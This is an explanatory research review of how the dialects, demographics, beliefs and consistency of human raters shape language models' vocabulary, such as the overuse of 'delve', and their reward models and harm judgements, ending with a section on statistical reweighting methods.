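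Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English and found no variety that used them unusually often. However, most of the corpus's national samples have only about a million words. In Wikipedia, the four forms of "delve" together occur about 2.7 times per million words. At that rate, a national sample would contain about three uses, and a sample from a country that used the word twice as often would contain five or six. Chance could easily produce or hide such a difference.

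Many people outside Britain and America recognised "delve" as part of their own English. When the investor Paul Graham wrote in April 2024 that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Their replies suggest that many countries share a formal English taught in schools, which a ranking of national varieties might not show.

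Workers may not write or judge in their own regional English. Ugwuanyi cites a 2022 study in which annotators in India, Kenya, the Philippines, Nigeria and elsewhere felt constrained by quality rules that reflected Western language norms.

### A first experiment in India

Hern's account concerns examples that workers wrote. Juzek and Ward tested whether workers might instead pass on a habit through their judgements. They recruited 201 people in India through Prolific and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper, both written by ChatGPT-3.5. In 30 of the pairs, one abstract had at least three of the 21 words and the other had none. In half of those, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. After exclusions, 607 ratings of the 30 pairs remained.

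Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the listed words, but the overall preference was not significant (p = 0.174). When one abstract opened with "delve", they chose the other about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the listed words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance in such a small sample.

Juzek and Ward suspect that their participants, who were probably young and interested in technology, already knew "delve" as a ChatGPT word. If so, the experiment came too late to show how the people who rated ChatGPT's answers before its release had reacted to the word. The abstracts were also awkward because ChatGPT had to work words like "surpasses" into summaries of papers where nothing was surpassed. That would make the text worse regardless of what a reader thought of the word.

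### Llama before and after instruction tuning

For a larger study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, drew their word list from two versions of a small model from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B. The base version has had only pre-training, while the Instruct version has also had instruction tuning, safety training and DPO. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, and each produced more than two million words. A word's score measures how much more often Instruct uses it:

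score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w)

Here f_I and f_B are the word's frequencies in the Instruct and base text. An increase of 1,000% is worth one point.

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8.3 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4.8 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2.8 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2.6 |

The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The overuse therefore came from some stage after pre-training. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible source and know of no evidence that instruction tuning has this effect. But their comparison can't rule out instruction tuning, because its demonstrations could have contained the same words.

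The scores of rare words are also unreliable. A frequency of 0.6 per million means only one or two occurrences in the base text, and one more occurrence would have roughly halved the score of "nuanced". "Radar" is probably on the list because several abstracts discussed radar and Instruct kept using the word while the base model did not.

To create pairs for people to judge, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers. They discarded abstracts shorter than 90 or longer than 110 words, and any that contained one of the 21 notorious words from the first study. "Delve" was one of the 21, so the experiment did not test it. They added up the word scores in each abstract, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts for each paper, and then kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. In those pairs, the high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

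The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each was asked to rate 20 of these pairs, plus five others that mostly checked attention and language ability. Nearly half were excluded from the analysis. The attention checks, which were instructions hidden in the text to click a particular button, ruled out 158 people. Another 18 repeatedly answered too fast, and 11 completed fewer than ten items. This left 213 people and 4,039 ratings.

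Participants chose the high-scoring abstract over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01 but understates the uncertainty, because it treats the ratings as independent even though each person supplied about 19 and each pair received about 135.

Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported z-score of 33.2 is for a test of whether 52.4% differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The z-score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, with a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%.

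The highest-scoring word, "nuanced", also seems to have put participants off. They chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference afterwards and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out in the same way as "delve".

### Dialect, age or haste

Even if the preference is real, the study can't connect it to regional English, because it had no British or American comparison group. Juzek and Ward leave the cause open. Their participants were 30 years old on average, and the people who rate answers for AI companies also tend to be young. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young people everywhere may like them more than older people do.

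Hurried raters may also take a scholarly word as a sign of quality, because this is quicker than judging whether an unfamiliar abstract makes sense. The study's speed filter would not have removed such raters, because it discarded a rating only if the person took less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time, or roughly 15 seconds for two abstracts.

Evidence from other languages also fits poorly with a purely regional explanation. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 mini continue news sentences and compared its words with those in the human originals. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Latvian, Turkish and Chinese. Nigerian English can't directly explain why the model overuses the Latvian verb "uzsvērt", but it might do so indirectly. Juzek notes that preferences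 learned from English feedback could spread to words with similar meanings in other languages.

The overused words also vary between developers and between model versions. In English, Juzek's ranking of overused words for GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini. In Juzek and Ward's first study, "delves" fell from 183 occurrences per million words in abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 in those by the later GPT-4o mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Different raters could cause such changes, but so could new instructions, new training data or a deliberate attempt to suppress "delve".

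### How a slight preference grows

Suppose that raters really do prefer the word-rich abstracts 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this win rate corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. In the ideal RLHF solution, the odds of a word-rich abstract a against a plainer abstract b are

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.1, the last factor is e^0.96, so training multiplies the odds of the word-rich abstract by about 2.6. If the two abstracts started out equally likely, the model would now choose the word-rich one 72% of the time. A stronger penalty (β = 1) would multiply the odds by only 1.1, and a weaker one (β = 0.05) by 6.8.

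This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to Llama or ChatGPT. Training doesn't normally reach the ideal solution. The abstracts in each pair also differed in many words, so the factor applies to a whole abstract, not to any single word. The exponential also magnifies the uncertainty in the experiment. With β = 0.1, the factor ranges from 0.8 to 9.1 across the 95% interval.

Llama Instruct used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model. With β = 0.1, preference training alone would need a win rate of about 58% to produce this increase, which is more than Juzek and Ward found. A smaller β, instruction tuning, or a stronger preference for that particular word could explain the difference.

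The arithmetic is the same for raters in Leeds and Lagos. It explains how an undetected preference could produce a noticeable habit, whatever caused the preference.

### Reward models and other varieties of English

Training could also change how well a model serves people who speak different kinds of English. Early evidence comes from *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), which tested 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. The models were given transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word and the other guesses, and had to guess the word themselves. Before fine-tuning, they did about equally badly whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Afterwards they generally did better with all three groups, but the gap between groups had grown from about 1 percentage point to as much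 as 17.1.

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of this gap. In one case it raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training had much less effect, and three of the four chat models were trained on GPT-4's judgements rather than people's. The gap is therefore poor evidence about how human raters' dialects affect a model.

An assistant may also not pick up its reward model's preferences. Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model called Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2023 Gallup poll (correlation 0.85), but the assistant trained with it did not share these rankings. They suggest that the training prompts rarely raised such questions. A slight preference for certain words can grow only if the training prompts lead to answers that the preference can affect.

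*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers used rule-based programs to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into this variety. Every reward model became less accurate at picking the better answer, by 4 points on average. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

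Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher scores to replies in White Mainstream English, Mire and colleagues' term for what others call Standard American English. Developers who use these scores would steer the conversation away from the user's variety. Some users may want that, since Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used that variety less desirable than one that used standard English.

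Some of the lower scores may be due to clumsy conversion. One converted answer contains "uploat" for "upload", and speakers rated other text from one of the programs about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American one and two showed no significant preference. But most of these texts were tweets, and the models scored them without a prompt, which is not how developers use reward models.

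*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a newer study, tested ten reward models by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the variety of English in the question. The effects were small and changed with the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to the standard version of problems about algorithms and slightly higher scores to the African American version of problems about logic and planning. Yang also had the models score single words as answers to a fixed question. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, such as "regardless". A word's score in isolation is therefore a poor guide to the score of a text that contains it. Juzek and Ward's method of adding up word scores may miss a similar difference between words and whole texts in human judgements.

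Part of the disadvantage arises before human feedback begins, so recruiting different raters would not remove that part. Yang's nine base models had an average loss per token about 0.56 higher on African American English versions of the same problems, which corresponds to a 75% higher perplexity.

Reward models' scores also match users' ratings more closely in some regions than in others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models with the ratings in PRISM and found that agreement differed by 3 to 8 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched regions. PRISM participants had discussed different subjects, so the gaps may have little to do with dialect.

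Preference data can change the variety of English that a model writes. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on pairs of answers. The rejected answer in each pair was the standard English original, and the preferred answer was a program's rewrite of it in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Judges found the output of models trained for one variety more dialectal than that of models trained more broadly, though preference training, the last stage, hardly changed benchmark scores.

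Ordinary raters don't prefer dialect so consistently. Painter and colleagues observe that today's chatbots reply in standard, US-leaning English whichever variety the user writes in. If chatbots had absorbed their raters' English as a whole, Indian words such as "prepone" (to move to an earlier time) should have become common along with "delve".

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

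None of these studies gave the same pairs of texts to raters from different regions. A decisive experiment would do so with raters in, for example, Nigeria, India, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. The texts in each pair would differ in only one word or phrase, such as "delves into" versus "examines". The groups would have similar ages, education and experience of paid rating, and a random half of each would work under time pressure.

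If haste is the cause, hurried raters in every country should favour "delves into" more than unhurried ones do, and if age is the cause, younger raters everywhere should favour it. Dialect would explain any difference between countries that remains after adjusting for haste and age. Some pairs should also test words that were more common in British than in Nigerian text before 2022. A dialect effect should make British raters favour those words, whereas a general liking for scholarly vocabulary should not.

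To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points between two groups, the experiment would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each. The regression in Juzek and Ward's 2025 study implies about four times as much variance as independent ratings would have. With similar clustering, the experiment would need about 27,000 ratings per group, or 19 from each of more than 1,400 people.

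Researchers would then have to check whether a model picks up the preference. They could train copies of one base model on the same prompts and answers, changing only which group supplied the judgements, and count how often each copy writes "delve". They should also train other copies on demonstrations written by each group, because Hern's explanation concerns written examples. Painter and colleagues, who work at two universities, put models of 4 to 8 billion parameters through similar stages of training, so the cost need not be prohibitive.

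The timing is harder to fix because many raters now know "delve" as a chatbot word, and people may have picked up some of the vocabulary themselves. Juzek found that in 2023–24 the words GPT overuses were on average 15% more common in news across the 34 languages than in 2020–21. People in Lagos and London may react differently to "delve" in an experiment today than they did in 2022. Regional words not known as AI words would give a cleaner test of the dialect explanation, though they could not show where "delve" itself came from.

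## Raters' backgrounds and judgements of harm

Developers also ask raters whether an answer is toxic, offensive or dangerous, and people with different politics and experiences may disagree. The make-up of a rating team could therefore affect what a model will say, but only if groups of raters judge the same text differently and the model learns that difference in training. Many studies have found differences between groups' ratings, though most of these differences are small. Far fewer studies have trained models on separate groups' ratings.

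### Who finds a post offensive

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including some from a scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

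Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their demographics did. On the prejudiced posts, participants' scores for racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with their average offensiveness ratings, and conservatism correlated at −0.37. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts as less toxic than liberals did, but rated the posts in African American English as more toxic. A filter trained on a mostly conservative team's labels might therefore let through more racism and block more harmless posts by Black users.

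Averaging over five posts reduces the randomness in individual ratings, which makes these correlations look stronger. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in a typical dataset. On prejudiced posts, only raters' beliefs showed associations that reached or approached statistical significance.

Sap and colleagues also examined PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. On prejudiced posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. People with such beliefs may have labelled its training data, or the detector may have missed prejudice expressed in polite words.

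In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset for evaluating the safety of chatbot conversations, in which they treated disagreement between raters as useful information. Two later studies, one of images and one of chatbot prompts, took the same approach.

### Larger and more balanced groups of raters

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. These participants rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, many of which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed about. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater, and 0.503 that a rater aged 18 to 27 gave a higher score than one aged 44 or over.

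The same raters also estimated how harmful others would find each image. On this question, the gender gap shrank to 0.52 and the gap between Black and white raters to 0.53. A developer could reduce the influence of raters' backgrounds by asking this question, but the answers would be guesses about other people's reactions.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model could combine traits. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27%. The researchers note that the prompts varied in harmfulness by design, which limits the share that traits could explain.

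In this dataset, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity and income had no significant effect of their own. In Sap's study, by contrast, liberals were the stricter group when rating prejudiced posts.

### 1,095 raters in two countries

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, examined how differences between groups' ratings affected models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, about three raters per response.

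All the prompts concerned gender so that participants with different backgrounds would judge the same subject. The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filtering. Ali and colleagues varied the responses by instructing the model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. They machine-translated the prompts and responses into German, and a native speaker checked the translations.

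Men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 in the regression tables of the paper's extended version (2025). If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree. Country, age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

The groups also differed on emotional awareness, the ability to identify and consider the user's emotions. Black participants rated the responses 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. If these percentages are also changes in odds, then where 50% of white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, 59% of Black participants would agree. Black and white participants gave nearly identical toxicity ratings, so a general habit of choosing "agree" would not explain the difference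 between them on emotional awareness.

The regressions include 14 comparisons on each of five dimensions, so three or four of the 70 should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. Ali and colleagues report seven that do. Six of these are below 1%, where chance would produce fewer than one on average, so most of the seven differences are probably real.

The studies use different scales, but all the results can be expressed as the chance that a person from one group gives a higher rating than a person from another. Rastogi and colleagues report their figures in this form. The other figures are approximate conversions that assume smooth distributions of ratings.

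| Judgement | Who is more likely to give the higher rating | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of prejudiced posts (Sap and colleagues) | Less racist half over more racist half, by belief score | 74% |
| Same | More liberal half over more conservative half | 67% |
| Same | Women over men | 59% |
| Same | Black over white participants | 58% |
| Harm in images (Rastogi and colleagues) | Black over white raters | 57% |
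| Same | Women over men | 55% |
| Same | Ages 18–27 over 44 and older | 50% |
| Toxicity of responses (Ali and colleagues) | Women over men | 53% |
| Emotional awareness of responses (Ali and colleagues) | Black over white participants | 56% |
| Same | Conservatives over liberals | 54% |

Demographic differences never raise the chance above 60%. The two largest figures are for differences in beliefs and politics, on posts about a subject those beliefs directly concern.

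### Disagreement inside each group

People in the same group also disagree with one another a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Men and women both scored 0.38.

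For each group, Rastogi and colleagues divided members' agreement with one another by their agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters but 0.99 for Latino raters and 0.98 for East Asian raters, who agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another. Narrower groups were sometimes more distinctive. The ratio was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. A developer who hired one older Black rater to represent Black users would miss much of what younger Black users thought.

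On everyday dilemmas, groups of raters hardly differ on average. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in 2,262 situations, with ten raters for each situation. In one, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Across situations, women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Raters in England and the United States both chose it 42% of the time. The largest age difference was also on empathy, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and older groups 41 to 42%.

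These averages could hide disagreement about individual situations. If women favoured the empathetic action in half the situations and men favoured it in the other half, their overall rates would be the same. The raters also came mostly from two countries, and the dilemmas dealt more with assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotions than with harm. The study is good evidence that these groups don't lean towards different kinds of advice overall, but it doesn't show that they would agree on how harmful a racist joke is.

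### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using equal amounts of data from both groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the responses for toxicity and emotional awareness.

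Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

Models trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants scored lower for emotional awareness, even though these participants had given the original responses *higher* scores for it. One possible explanation is that training changes a model less when its raters already find most responses emotionally aware. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which judged the models, may apply a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of white or liberal raters. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its judgements 85% of the time, but their view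 of emotional awareness may not match that of the Black participants. The models differ, but new ratings from each group would be needed to tell which model serves that group better.

The comparisons also rest on fewer people than the total of 1,095. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings per dimension, and the matching white sample had to be equally small. Testing seven models shows that the effect doesn't depend on one model, but all seven learned from the same people, so anything unusual about those 138 would affect every result. Training models on two random halves of the participants and measuring how much those models differ would be a useful control, but the main paper doesn't report this comparison.

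The study has other limitations. Men and women may be more likely to disagree about gender than about other topics, so the gender effect may be smaller elsewhere. One uncensored model wrote all the responses, and some were violent or openly sexist, which is rare in responses from current assistants. The sample also included few conservatives, older people or gender minorities.

### A larger effect from combining the ratings

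Raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling these disagreements and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| The average rating for each response | 22.9 |
| The majority rating | 15.8 |
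| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than taking a majority vote did, more than twice the effect of the raters' gender. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that discarding it suppresses minority views.

Part of the gap probably comes from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 data points, while a majority vote gives at most one for each of the 1,761 responses. Requiring full agreement leaves perhaps 260 responses, which may be too few for a model to learn much from.

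Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though, like a majority vote, it leaves only one rating per response. It also removes the disagreement from the data, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a single 3. Averaging may have helped because every rating influenced the label. A strong objection from one person out of three changes an average but has no effect on a majority vote. This is a good reason to average ratings instead of taking a vote, but weaker evidence that a model needs to see the disagreement itself.

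The rating scale mattered about as much as the raters' background. Training reduced toxicity by 24.2 points when Ali and colleagues used a five-point scale, and by 19.8 points when they collapsed the same ratings into "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones. The training method had a larger effect. When the models had to become both less toxic and more emotionally aware, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 2.0.

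In these comparisons, success means lower toxicity. A developer who wanted a model to reflect its raters' views accurately would need a different test, because the method that reduces toxicity most could make the model more cautious than the raters wanted.

### Opinions that the ratings never mention

If raters' backgrounds affect a model's answers about gender, they might also affect its opinions on subjects the raters never discussed. In 2025 researchers showed that a similar effect can occur between AI models. A model trained on number sequences generated by another model that preferred owls began to prefer owls too.

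Researchers at Stanford University looked for a human version of this effect in PRISM. They took about 600 pairs of responses from participants in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations in which participants could choose any subject. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's preferences. Then they compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

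Training a copy on one country's preferences did not reliably make it match that country's opinions. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The copy trained on British preferences matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean copy did.

The copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but only three of 22 features differed reliably, and about one would do so by chance. A classifier correctly identified the copy from its style 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied between tests.

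A half-billion-parameter model trained on 600 examples may be too small a test to reveal a subtle effect, but Ali and colleagues obtained a similar result with larger models. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on liberals' or white participants' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. So far, there is evidence that raters' backgrounds affect how a model behaves on the quality they rate, but not that the effects spread to other subjects.

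### Whose opinions a finished model matches

Another line of research examines whose opinions finished models most resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to political surveys with Americans' answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) extended this approach to reward models. The reward models matched several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to solve these problems.

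*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared how four small models and individual people labelled harmful posts. The models' labels were least like those of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect that the pre-training text caused this.

The match may be poor because young African men were missing from the rating team, from the web pages used in pre-training, or from both, and a developer can't tell which from the match alone. Hiring more African raters might therefore correct the wrong stage.

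A model can also fail to match any population because its answers vary too little. In the dilemmas that divided Taubenfeld's raters evenly, repeated answers from a single model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Even answers from ten different models agreed more than 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to recommend one action, but the models were free to choose different ones. A more representative rating team would not by itself restore this variety, because ordinary preference training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a slight majority of raters prefer.

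### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some apparent differences between groups may come from how people respond to the task. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

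To find the effect on majority verdicts, they gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in random groups of the same rater's scores

A score well below 1 means the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small teams by repeatedly drawing five raters, and counted a prompt as harmful when most of the five rated it above 50.

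The 18.6% figure in the study's main result, the share of prompts on which removing inconsistent raters reversed the verdict, seems too high. An appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, and the two counts together make about 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably comes from adding them. Similarly, the 13-point difference in mean ratings is the gap between the two halves, whereas removing the less consistent half would raise the average of the whole pool by only about 6.6 points.

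The less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, but the way consistency is measured may explain part of that. PluriHarms has mild and severe prompts on the same theme. Someone who gives every prompt about child safety a 95 counts as consistent, while someone who rates an innocent question lower than a dangerous one counts as less consistent and also has a lower average. Removing the second person would raise the team's average harm rating without making its judgements more careful.

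Inconsistency can still look like a difference in values. Suppose careful raters give a set of prompts an average of 70 and hurried raters give it 57. If 30% of one group and 60% of another are hurried, the group averages will be 66.1 and 62.2, even though careful members of both groups hold the same views. A developer might interpret the four-point gap as a cultural difference and train a separate model for each group. In PluriHarms, however, demographics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so inconsistency is unlikely to account for the group differences there. It could matter more in a dataset where one group worked longer shifts or in a second language.

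Raters may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If the first reading is more common in one country than in another, the two countries' ratings will differ even if people in both want the same things from a chatbot. Asking the question twice won't reveal the problem, because each rater will give the same answer again. Ali and colleagues reduced this risk by giving participants definitions, but their definition of toxicity included rudeness, threats and attacks on groups, which participants could weigh differently.

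Random inconsistency hides real differences between groups because it adds noise to every group's ratings. The low agreement within groups could therefore come from diverse opinions, careless answers or both. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5 to 8% of their items a second time. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### When the make-up of a team matters

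The gender gap in toxicity ratings matters little by the arithmetic used earlier for groups A and B. Suppose a team that is 80% men rates responses for users who are half men and half women. If 50% of women and 45% of men find a response toxic, the team will underestimate the share of users who object by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. Few developers would notice this, and a vote among three raters would add far more random error to any single label.

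Raters' beliefs can matter much more when the content concerns those beliefs. For the prejudiced posts in Sap's study, a correlation of −0.51 implies that about 67% of people in the less racist half, but only 33% in the more racist half, would rate the posts as more offensive than the typical participant did. In a team with 80% of its members from the more racist half, about 40% would do so, compared with 50% in a balanced team. The error would be smaller for a single post, because each rating here is an average over five posts, but a filter trained on the team's ratings could repeat it across millions.

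Raters' backgrounds deserve the most attention when the task concerns racism, dialect or another subject on which people's beliefs differ sharply. For general toxicity and emotional tone, the measured effects on trained models are around 3 to 5 percentage points, and a developer may gain more by averaging ratings and using a finer scale. For everyday advice, there is little sign that recruiting raters with a different mix of ages, genders or English-speaking home countries would change the average recommendation.

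Matching a team of raters to the census would only partly solve the problem on the most divisive subjects. Racist beliefs vary within every demographic group, so two teams with identical proportions of men, women, Black people and white people could still differ widely in what they find offensive. A developer can detect such differences only by asking raters about the relevant beliefs as well as their age and ethnicity.

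## Reweighting existing data

A polling company that reaches too few young voters can give more weight to those it does reach. A developer can reweight its existing demonstrations and judgements in the same way, without hiring anyone new. Reweighting gives the right answer if two conditions hold, but one may fail because of who signs up as a rater, even when the weighted data appear to match the population.

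### Importance weights

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over source inputs, while the developer wants a low average over target inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns one average into the other:

Σₓ p_T(x) · loss(x) = Σₓ p_S(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · loss(x)

The right side of the equation averages over the source data, weighting each example by w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). This ratio, called the importance weight, multiplies the example's loss in training. If coding questions make up 10% of contractors' prompts and 30% of customers' prompts, each coding example from a contractor counts three times. The equation assumes covariate shift, meaning that people in both populations respond to a given x in the same way.

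*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when such weights help. If no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the true responses, the ratio p_T/p_S is the best weight in large samples. For example, a straight line can closely fit only part of a curve, and the weights determine which part. If some setting can reproduce the true responses, unweighted training is best, because it finds that setting anyway and weights only add random error. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between the full ratio and equal weights.

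A large language model may be flexible enough to need little reweighting of prompts, but reweighting people still matters. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the model is given the prompt but not the group, so it has to learn a single average response, and the weights determine how much each group contributes to it.

Group A made up 80% of the raters but 40% of the users, so its weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Group B made up 20% of the raters and 60% of the users, so its weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3. With 10,000 labels, the correction looks like this:

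| Group | Labels | Labels for answer 1 | Weight | Weighted labels | Weighted labels for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 7,200 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| B | 2,000 | 400 | 3 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 7,600 | | 10,000 | 4,800 |

The share for answer 1 falls from 0.76 to 0.48, which is what the users themselves would have given.

### Post-stratification and raking

Survey researchers call this correction post-stratification. They divide respondents into cells, such as women aged 18 to 29 with a degree, and give everyone in a cell the same weight, the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. But the number of cells grows quickly as characteristics are added. Seven characteristics with four categories each produce 16,384 cells, and PRISM had only 1,500 participants, so most cells would be empty and a few people would carry very large weights.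 Researchers also need to know how large each cell is in the population, but a census may publish only the totals for each characteristic.

Raking needs only the target population's separate totals for each trait, such as gender and age. For example, a pool of 100 raters might have 50 younger men, 20 younger women, 20 older men and 10 older women, while the target population is 50% women and 60% older people. The first step multiplies the women's weights by 50/30 and the men's by 50/70. Half the weighted pool is now female, but older people make up only 31% of it. The second step adjusts the weights by age in the same way, which brings older people to 60% and raises the women's share to 51.6%. After one more adjustment for gender, both totals are within 0.1 percentage points of their targets.

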